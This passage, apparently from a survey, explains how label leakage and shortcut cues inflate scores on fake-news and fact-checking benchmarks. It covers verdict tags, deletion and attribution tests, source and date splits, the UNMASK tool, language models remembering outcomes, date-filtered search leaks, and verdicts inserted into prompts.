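PMI also doesn't distinguish verdict words from topic words, so someone has to read the list. Zhou and colleagues found that the words in FakeNewsNet titles most strongly associated with unreliable articles included "trump", "brad" and "pitt". They attribute this to the fact-checking sites' choice of stories, since most of the unreliable articles had clickbait titles about celebrities.

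### Models that see only part of the input

A tag-only model is a partial-input baseline whose only input is whether a statement has a tag. In the worked example it scores 80%, so a full classifier that also scores 80% may not be using the content of the claims.

A classifier can match the tag-only model's score without relying on tags, for example by judging content correctly 80% of the time. Its errors would be different, though. The tag-only model catches every tagged false statement and misses every untagged one, while a classifier that judged content would miss similar shares of both. Calculating recall separately for tagged and untagged false statements takes a few minutes and would show the difference.

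Thibault and colleagues use a check that doesn't require knowing the cue. They remove common function words from a dataset, take the 40 most frequent remaining words, and train a random forest to predict the label from these words alone. They then compare its macro-F1 with that of random guesses made in proportion to the class sizes. Six of the 26 claim datasets they tested failed:

| Dataset | Random forest | Random guessing | Difference |
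|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | 0.822 | 0.500 | 0.322 |
| MM-COVID | 0.771 | 0.512 | 0.259 |
| Twitter16 | 0.664 | 0.433 | 0.231 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 0.668 | 0.500 | 0.168 |
| Twitter15 | 0.622 | 0.489 | 0.133 |
| CoAID | 0.609 | 0.502 | 0.107 |

Six of the eight datasets of longer texts also failed, with scores from 0.622 to 0.918. ISOT and the Bangla dataset BanFakeNews tied for the highest score.

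In IFND, an Indian dataset, the word "fact" occurs in 9,367 false claims and only 17 true ones. The false claims came from fact-checkers' columns and the true ones from news outlets, so the word is probably left over from headlines that began with "Fact check". In other datasets, the words that predict the label refer to topics. For example, "Harris" occurs in 2,584 false claims in TruthSeeker2023 and no true ones. So individual words can predict the label even in a dataset that contains no leaked verdicts.

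Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. FEVER passed with 0.413 even though its claims contain cues. The strongest cues are phrases such as "did not", which a list of single words can't represent, and lists of function words often include "not". FakeCovid, which consists entirely of fact-checks, passed with 0.499. After Thibault and colleagues standardised its labels, only about 1% of the claims labelled true or false were true, so a program that always answered "false" would score almost exactly 0.499.

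A simple model that uses all the words is a more sensitive test. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing it with the best available classifier and reading its most heavily weighted words. On Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, logistic regression was 86.9% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the published BERT-based models. If a large language model is no more accurate than a model that counts words, the labels probably depend on something shallow.

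Thibault and colleagues also recommend reading at least 25 correct and 25 incorrect predictions, chosen at random. In the worked example, about nine of the 25 correct ones would carry a tag, so a reader would notice immediately. But a cue that occurs in 1% of examples would be missing from a sample of 25 about 78% of the time.

### Deleting and inserting the cue

A deletion test removes the cue from the test set and scores the same classifier again without retraining it. An insertion test adds the cue to true statements and counts how many predictions change from "true" to "false". The most accurate classifiers at the two levels of tag coverage in the worked example would give these results:

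| | Trained at 50% tag coverage | Trained at 60% tag coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the benchmark | 77.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a tag-only model | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy after deleting the tags | 70% | 50% |
| "True" predictions that change after adding a tag | 100% | 100% |

The insertion test shows that a classifier reacts to the tag, but it can't distinguish the two classifiers, because both flag everything that has a tag. The deletion test measures how well each classifier does without a tag, and only the one trained at 50% coverage has learned anything useful.

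Both tests need a control, because any odd edit might disturb a classifier. If adding "(Monday)" changes as many predictions as adding "(False)", the classifier may be reacting to brackets at the end of a sentence. In a dataset where only false claims end in brackets, that would still be a shortcut, but it would not depend on the word "false".

A classifier whose performance drops only slightly after the tag is deleted may still rely on other cues. If the tagged statements also contain "posts on social media", for example, the classifier can use that phrase instead. Verma had the same problem when deleting the agency's name from ISOT. For evidence-based classifiers, the equivalent test is to withhold the leaked documents, as Glockner and colleagues did.

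Researchers can also vary how often the cue matches the label. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) added the suffix "xxxx" to 90% of negative training texts and "yyyy" to the other 10%, and did the reverse for positive texts. In its test sets, the suffix matched the label 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the suffix would score those same percentages, while one that ignored it would score about the same on every set. A steeper drop in accuracy across the sets means the classifier relies more on the suffix.

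In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case, in which the cue points to the wrong label. For instance, they had a language model rewrite real and false texts in a formal or informal tone, and reversed the pairing of tone and label between training and testing. The average accuracy of a BERT classifier across 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 8.8%. A classifier that ignored tone would have stayed near 78%, and one that used only tone would have scored zero, so this one relied on tone almost completely.

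The rewriting itself seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. When the language model was supposed to imitate younger or older writers, expert annotators could hardly tell the two apart, and accuracy fell only to 73.4%. However, BERT's own weights stayed fixed and only a small network on top of it was trained, so a fully trained model might behave differently.

The opposite approach is to change the facts and keep everything else the same. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) reports such a test for detectors that compare a text with a picture. When the altered passage made up at most 5% of the text, the proposed system detected 54 of 151 altered items and a standard fine-tuned model detected 23. A detector that misses such edits relies too little on the relevant details, but the test does not show what it relies on instead.

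### Word-attribution methods

Attribution methods give each word a score for its contribution to a prediction, so they can reveal cues that nobody thought to delete. For the logistic regression in the Eastbrook example, the scores are the weights, and the tag contributes 5 of the total 5.2. Neural networks need more elaborate methods. SHAP, one of the most popular, estimates how much adding a word to each possible combination of the other words changes the output on average.

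González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, applied SHAP to a covid-19 disinformation classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.984. The influential words included "URL" and the dollar sign, both from "$URL$", the placeholder that had replaced web links during cleaning. This is the danger described earlier for "[TAG]". Names such as "Rwanda" and "Netflix" also strongly influenced the classifier.

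They then deleted links, hashtags, user names and emoticons, and replaced names with categories such as "person" or "location". Macro-F1 on the original dataset fell to 0.963. To see whether the changes helped elsewhere, they trained on each of three covid-19 datasets in turn and tested on the other two. The average score in these tests rose from 0.37 to 0.57. So the classifiers had relied on at least some of the deleted or replaced material, although the experiment doesn't show which parts mattered. A score of 0.57 isn't far above guessing, so removing the cues that SHAP found did not produce a good classifier.

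Attribution methods can also miss a cue that the model certainly uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial tokens that determined the label into film reviews and online comments. Models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with the tokens, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, so the tokens had to be what mattered. The researchers then checked how often each method ranked those tokens highest. The table gives the range over three datasets, with the better settings for the last two methods:

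| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens together | LSTM, one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–58% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 69–99% | 47–71% | 100% |
| LIME | 98–100% | 59–88% | 100% |

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's numerical representation. Its size was the best guide to which words BERT relied on but was unreliable for the LSTM, while the reverse held for the gradient multiplied by the input. LIME, which hides random words and fits a simple model to the results, did well on single tokens but less well on pairs, which matters because a model may split "(False)" into several tokens. These results come from one training run per model, and SHAP was not tested.

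Anyone using an attribution method should first plant a known cue and check that the method finds it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) treats a similar check as a precondition, because a measurement that misses a deliberately inserted word can't support any claim about what the model uses.

A deletion test can then confirm the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. In the Eastbrook example, removing the tag lowers the probability of disinformation from 99% to 55%. Keeping only the tag leaves the probability at 99% if the model's constant is zero.

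Attribution can miss the cause of the most harmful errors, in which the classifier calls an untagged false claim true. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in an image model that had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch, and so often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard attribution method couldn't reveal the cause, because the misclassified picture had no patch to highlight. Finding the cause required tracing the error back to the training images. For text, a simpler precaution is to run the attribution method on correct predictions as well as errors.

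### Splits by source, topic and date

Testing on new sources, topics or dates requires retraining the classifier, but testers don't need to know in advance which cue it relies on. When Zhou and colleagues tested title-only classifiers on websites absent from the training data, logistic regression fell from 77.5% to 67.2% and RoBERTa from 85.2% to 70.4%. RoBERTa's lead shrank from about 8 points to 3, so recognising websites probably accounted for much of its advantage. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) also splits mainstream sources by political leaning, using left-leaning ones for training and right-leaning ones for validation and testing.

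Thibault and colleagues trained a random forest on the date alone to see whether dates reveal the labels. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.983 on BanFakeNews and 0.959 on Twitter16. Few datasets record dates, so this check is often impossible.

Wan and colleagues split existing datasets so that a natural cue, such as positive or negative sentiment, went with one label in training and the opposite label in testing. With such a split of Twitter16, DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was 25% accurate, compared with 75% when trained on a random set of the same size. But a similar split by writing style raised its accuracy on a multilingual dataset from 63.0% to 92.6%, so results from a single dataset call for caution.

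None of these splits can reveal that a classifier relies on a verdict tag if the tag occurs in both the training and the test data. If a fact-checker tags all its claims, the tag will also appear in claims on new topics or from later dates. A more useful test is to train the classifier on claims from fact-checkers that add tags and test it on claims from those that don't. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the classifier relies on the tags, but it could also result from a change of country or subject, so a deletion test on the original data is needed to confirm the cause.

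### Automated discovery with UNMASK

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates both the search for cues and the test of whether a model uses them:

1. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text.
2. The system repairs faulty code, removes duplicates, and keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
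3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The system compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability of its label falls significantly and by more than a set minimum.

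On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, of which ten passed the second step. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15 percentage points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

When the premise contained "always" or a similar word and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of "contradiction" were ten times as high, yet the test did not show that either model used this pattern. The paper presents this as proof that a strong association doesn't guarantee use. That is true in principle, but removing the pattern still lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 7 points. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

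On two sets of film reviews, *UNMASK* found no shortcuts among the 13 word patterns it could test, although all 13 predicted the label. This makes sense because the edits preserved the reviewer's opinion. If replacing "terrible" with another negative word changes nothing, the classifier is responding to the opinion rather than to that word.

*UNMASK* can also find patterns that word counts miss. In a dataset of toxic comments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. *UNMASK* found patterns covering six of the eight demographic groups in the dataset's annotations, and both classifiers were more likely to label a comment toxic if it mentioned one of those six groups.

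The edits are the weakest step. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label, but an edit that does so can still change other properties of the text. The system also often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

The experiments in *UNMASK* don't include disinformation data, but a verdict tag would be an easy case. One line of code can detect "(False)" and another can delete it, so the edit doesn't need a language model. A fact-checker's way of paraphrasing rumours would be much harder to find, because *UNMASK* can't detect differences in style or topic that don't reduce to a simple rule.

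## Do large language models avoid the problem?

Large language models avoid only part of the problem. A model that gets instructions instead of training examples can't learn that "(False)" marks one class of a dataset, so it has no basis for treating a missing tag as a sign of truth. In the earlier example with 60% tag coverage, a model that labelled every tagged statement false and classified 70% of the untagged statements correctly would score 79%. Without the tags it would score 70%, whereas the trained classifier fell to 50%. The tags would inflate the language model's score but not weaken its ability to classify untagged statements, unless someone fine-tuned it on the tagged data.

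Verdicts can still reach a large language model in other ways. The fact-check may have been in the huge collection of text used to pre-train the model. The model may also find the fact-check through a web search, or the prompt may already contain the verdict.

### Outcomes the model remembers

In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), the language model GPT-4o was almost perfect on old Snopes stories, possibly because it had read about them in pre-training. The stories might also be easy, so a high score alone can't prove that it had.

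*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, published in October 2026, tests for memory more directly. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged AVeriTeC claims as true or false without any evidence, then judged them again after a program had replaced names, places and dates with placeholders. In the claim "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", the program replaced "Russia" with a placeholder for a place and "COVID-19", which it mistook for a person, with a placeholder for a person. The model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

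The test covered 2,554 claims, 819 of them true. Two other models took it as well:

| Model | Accuracy, names shown | Recall on true claims, names shown | Recall on true claims, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| phi-4 | 71.7% | 27.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2-XL | 60.6% | 39.4% | 68.6% |

With the names hidden, Qwen answered "false" to almost every claim, but its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. It lost about 240 correct answers on true claims and gained about 160 on false ones, which left its accuracy about the same as the 67.9% it would have scored by always answering "false".

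Hiding the names also makes a claim harder to judge for a model that doesn't remember the outcome. GPT-2-XL served as a control because its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Its recall on true claims rose when the names were hidden. Its confidence also shifted by about the same amount on true and false claims, while Qwen lost about three times as much confidence on true claims as on false ones. The paper concludes that Qwen's drop is mostly due to remembered outcomes.

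That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a weak control. It was less accurate than always answering "false", so it had little relevant knowledge for hiding the names to remove. A capable model trained only on text from before 2020 would still have learned who Kanye West is, and might use that to judge whether he was running for president. Hiding his name would remove this legitimate clue too. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen relied on what it had learned about the names, but not how much of that was memory of the outcome. It also can't show whether Qwen learned the outcome from a fact-check or from ordinary news.

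The paper also tests ways to remove remembered outcomes. It trains a small classifier on Qwen's internal representation of each claim and its evidence, then measures how well that representation predicts a summary of what later happened, beyond what the evidence reveals. Shrinking the representation from eight numbers to two reduced this measure from 0.168 to 0.046, while macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.577. A training penalty on outcome information removed only about half as much per point of macro-F1 lost. Some outcome information remained after every treatment. The measure is rough because 41% of the summaries contained a verdict word or a negation, which partly revealed the label.

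### Claims newer than the model

One remedy is to test models on claims published after their training data ends. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose that is extended every quarter. It rates each claim on a scale from −1 to 1 and scores models by their mean squared error. Without web search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before a model's training cutoff to above 0.8 on later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The later claims include more videos, but the error also rose on text-only claims.

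Later claims could still be harder for other reasons. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) avoids this problem by comparing claims from the same three months. The researchers collected 901 English claims published in late 2025, had six models write a fact-check of each from memory, and compared the facts in these articles with those in the published fact-checks. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the facts matched closely enough on three measures for the claim to count as potentially contaminated, meaning that the model may already have known the relevant evidence. When the models could also search the web, all six did better on these claims than on the rest, by 2 to 11 points of macro-F1.

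Much of this prior knowledge is legitimate, however. One of the claims was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can refute it from his birth year and the minimum age for senators, both of which would also be available to it in real use. He et al. count such claims as contaminated because they want to test whether a system can find evidence, but the knowledge helps a user who only wants the right answer. Claims that a model can settle this way may also be easier in general, so the 11 points do not measure leakage.

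The problem is worse for older benchmarks. The newest claim in AVeriTeC's development set dates from October 2020, so a current model's training data probably includes how most of the stories turned out.

Results on new claims vary widely. The six models that He and colleagues tested were 49% to 64% accurate, even with web search, on the 154 claims that none of the models seemed to know about. On *VeriTaS* claims from early 2026, which are newer than all the tested models, Rothermel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right one of three broad ratings 62.2% of the time without search and 89.6% with it. The two tests differ in difficulty because He and colleagues removed the claims that background knowledge could settle, while half of the *VeriTaS* claims are true statements that language models wrote by correcting false ones.

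### Fact-checks found by search

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 language models thousands of PolitiFact claims to rate on PolitiFact's own scale. Web search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35. These two models linked to the PolitiFact article that ruled on the claim in 46% and 44% of their answers, respectively. The links show that the verdict was available to the models but don't prove that they copied it. Gemini models with search almost never gave links and did worse than the same models without search.

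Researchers can block pages that leak a verdict. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excludes well-known American fact-checking sites, along with any search result that mentions words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". This leaves 667 claims with no evidence, which fits Glockner and colleagues' argument that fact-checkers are often the only ones who contradict a false claim.

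Another approach is to limit the search to pages from before the claim. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, show that the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo don't do this reliably. They took 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, such as whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. For each question, they collected about 100 pages that were supposed to predate it:

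| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer away | 41.0% | 54.8% |

They found four causes. A missile database from 2017 was updated until 2023. A news article from 2016 was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and didn't mention a war, which showed that there had not been one.

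These leaks made a language model look much better at forecasting. El Lahib and colleagues measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 93 questions where a page revealed the answer, the model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with the leaking ones.

A system that reads ten pages instead of 100 would come across fewer leaks. A language model also counted the leaks, and its ratings matched those of human annotators on only 76% of a sample, although most disagreements were small. The questions were about forecasts rather than rumours, but the same causes could affect fact-checking. For example, an old article about Eastbrook's water supply might now have a link beside it headed "No, the mayor didn't sell the water supply".

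Even a search that returned only old pages could be biased, because today's ranking reflects what people have learned since those pages were written. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the pandemic. The results prominently included pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only later.

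A model's memory can also affect the search for evidence. Some systems have a language model write a likely answer first and use it as the search query. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested this on three fact-checking benchmarks and found that it helped on average only when the correct evidence supported what the model had written. The model may therefore have been recalling the evidence instead of guessing.

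### Evidence published after the claim

Blocking fact-checkers' sites still leaves other pages written after the claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* estimates how much these pages help. It uses the web evidence from AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers, after removing fact-checkers' pages from both.

Neither dataset gives a publication date for every page, so the first step was to recover the dates. A program opened each page at its original address, or an archived copy if that failed. It looked for a date in the web address, then in the publication data embedded in the page, then in other date fields. For AVeriTeC, it found the following:

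| Best date available | Share of 5,565 pieces of evidence |
|---|---|
| Date in the web address | 9.6% |
| Embedded publication date | 28.8% |
| Other date field | 1.7% |
| Only the date of an archived copy | 40.5% |
| None | 19.4% |

If an archived copy of a page is older than the claim, so is the page, but a later copy doesn't show which came first. The point-in-time evidence therefore includes only items that the program could date to the day of the claim or earlier. This rule excludes later pages and also every older page without a usable date. Nobody checked a sample of the recovered dates by hand.

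Qwen3-14B then judged 2,513 AVeriTeC claims, with up to five pieces of evidence for each. Its accuracy was as follows (the gains come from unrounded figures):

| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | All evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No point-in-time evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some point-in-time evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

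The overall gain of 6.3 points combines the effect of hindsight with the effect of having any evidence at all. For 54% of the claims, the model had no point-in-time evidence, so the gain of 9.0 points on those claims is the difference between having some evidence and having none. For the other claims, the model had evidence both times, so the gain of 3.1 points is closer to the effect of hindsight in the strict sense. Even that is an upper limit for those claims, because the date rule also removed old pages that the program couldn't date. Averaged over all the claims, the 3.1-point gain accounts for only about 1.4 of the 6.3 points.

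Some of the 9.0 points could come from hindsight too, but the dates are too incomplete to tell. Only 7.7% of the evidence the model read in the unfiltered condition had a reliable date after the claim. Another 60% had no date or only a late archived copy.

On QuanTemp++, including later evidence changed accuracy by 0.05 points. This small change doesn't show that later evidence is harmless, because 91% of the unfiltered evidence met the point-in-time rule, and for 70% of the claims the model read the same evidence with and without the filter.

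A system can also appear unaffected by later evidence because it ignores all evidence. The small classifier trained on Qwen's internal representation did no better on AVeriTeC with the later evidence than without it, and it was more accurate when given only the claim.

### Verdicts in the prompt

A language model can simply repeat a ruling contained in the evidence in its prompt, as the tests with PolitiFact's articles in *Recon, Answer, Verify* showed. DeVerna and colleagues deliberately put verdicts into the prompt. They had a language model summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles and added the verdict in brackets to the end of each summary. A search program then gave the models the three, six or nine summaries most similar to each claim.

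Giving models fact-check summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries, while models without search or summaries scored about 0.1 to 0.3. DeVerna and colleagues take this as evidence that leading models can work out the right label from good information. But the right summary was among the top three retrieved for 96% of the claims, so a model could score very well by finding it and copying the verdict. They didn't test summaries with the verdicts removed, which would have distinguished copying from reasoning.

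Models also tend to follow labels that are wrong. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had gotten right without the note. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the words "verified source" changed the most. In most of the models, a user who claimed to be an expert had less influence than the verified source.

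Citations can mislead models too. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models and found that adding a citation to a claim, whether real or invented, increased their errors. Reasoning before answering doesn't fully protect a model. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that false appeals to authority swayed reasoning models more often on factual questions than on questions of preference.

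None of these experiments put a wrong fact-check label on a news claim. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, labelled Snopes and PolitiFact headlines as confirmed false or confirmed true. But their labels always agreed with the fact-checkers on whether a headline was true or false, and the study measured the models' simulated emotions, not their judgement of truth. The trivia results suggest that many models would follow a wrong label. Reversing the cue, with "(True)" on false statements and "(False)" on true ones, would be an easy way to test this.

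Trusting a verified source is often sensible, since the source usually has more information than the model. It becomes a problem only when someone takes the resulting score as a measure of the model's own judgement.

### When is a published fact-check legitimate evidence?

When an old rumour resurfaces, a system should find the existing fact-check, and it can then direct readers to a professional's reasoning. DeVerna and colleagues argue that automated fact-checking should rely more on curated collections of fact-checks. If the task is to match claims with existing checks, the system is supposed to find the verdict, and a macro-F1 of 0.90 is a fair measure of success. Researchers already treat this as a separate task, and Rothermel and colleagues list benchmarks for claim matching and fact-check retrieval apart from those for judging claims.

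The same score is weak evidence of how well a model would judge new claims, which have no fact-check to find. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of their claims were old and that performance on breaking news may be worse. Rothermel and colleagues argue that realistic fact-checking usually concerns new claims, so their benchmark bars systems from using evidence published after the claim.

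How much this matters depends on how many claims already have a fact-check. Suppose a system is right about 95% of the claims that have one and 65% of those that don't. It could score 95% on a benchmark built from fact-checkers' archives, but if only 5% of the claims it was given in use had already been checked, it would be right 66.5% of the time. That 5% matches the share of WhatsApp messages for which Gomes and colleagues found fact-checks, although some of the other messages may have contained nothing to check.

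A published verdict can also become outdated. Facebook used to remove posts claiming that covid-19 was man-made, but it reversed this policy on 27 May 2021, when the idea that the virus had leaked from a laboratory was getting serious attention. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* uses this case to show that the available knowledge about a claim can change. A system that copied the earlier ruling would have repeated it with the same confidence after the reversal.

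Excluding everything published after the claim may be too strict. A moderator who reviews a post three days after it appeared can use news from those three days, and RAEGNet likewise accepts later facts as evidence as long as they don't state the verdict. A fairer test would allow any page that existed by the time the system would be used, including fact-checks, and report scores separately for claims with and without an existing fact-check.

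Such a test might show that some claims can't be judged early. If good evidence against a rumour usually appears only after the rumour has spread, no system can do well in the first hours, however capable its model is. *No Hindsight* doesn't establish how often this happens. It found no point-in-time evidence for 54% of the AVeriTeC claims, but it can't separate the claims that had none from those with pages that the program failed to date.
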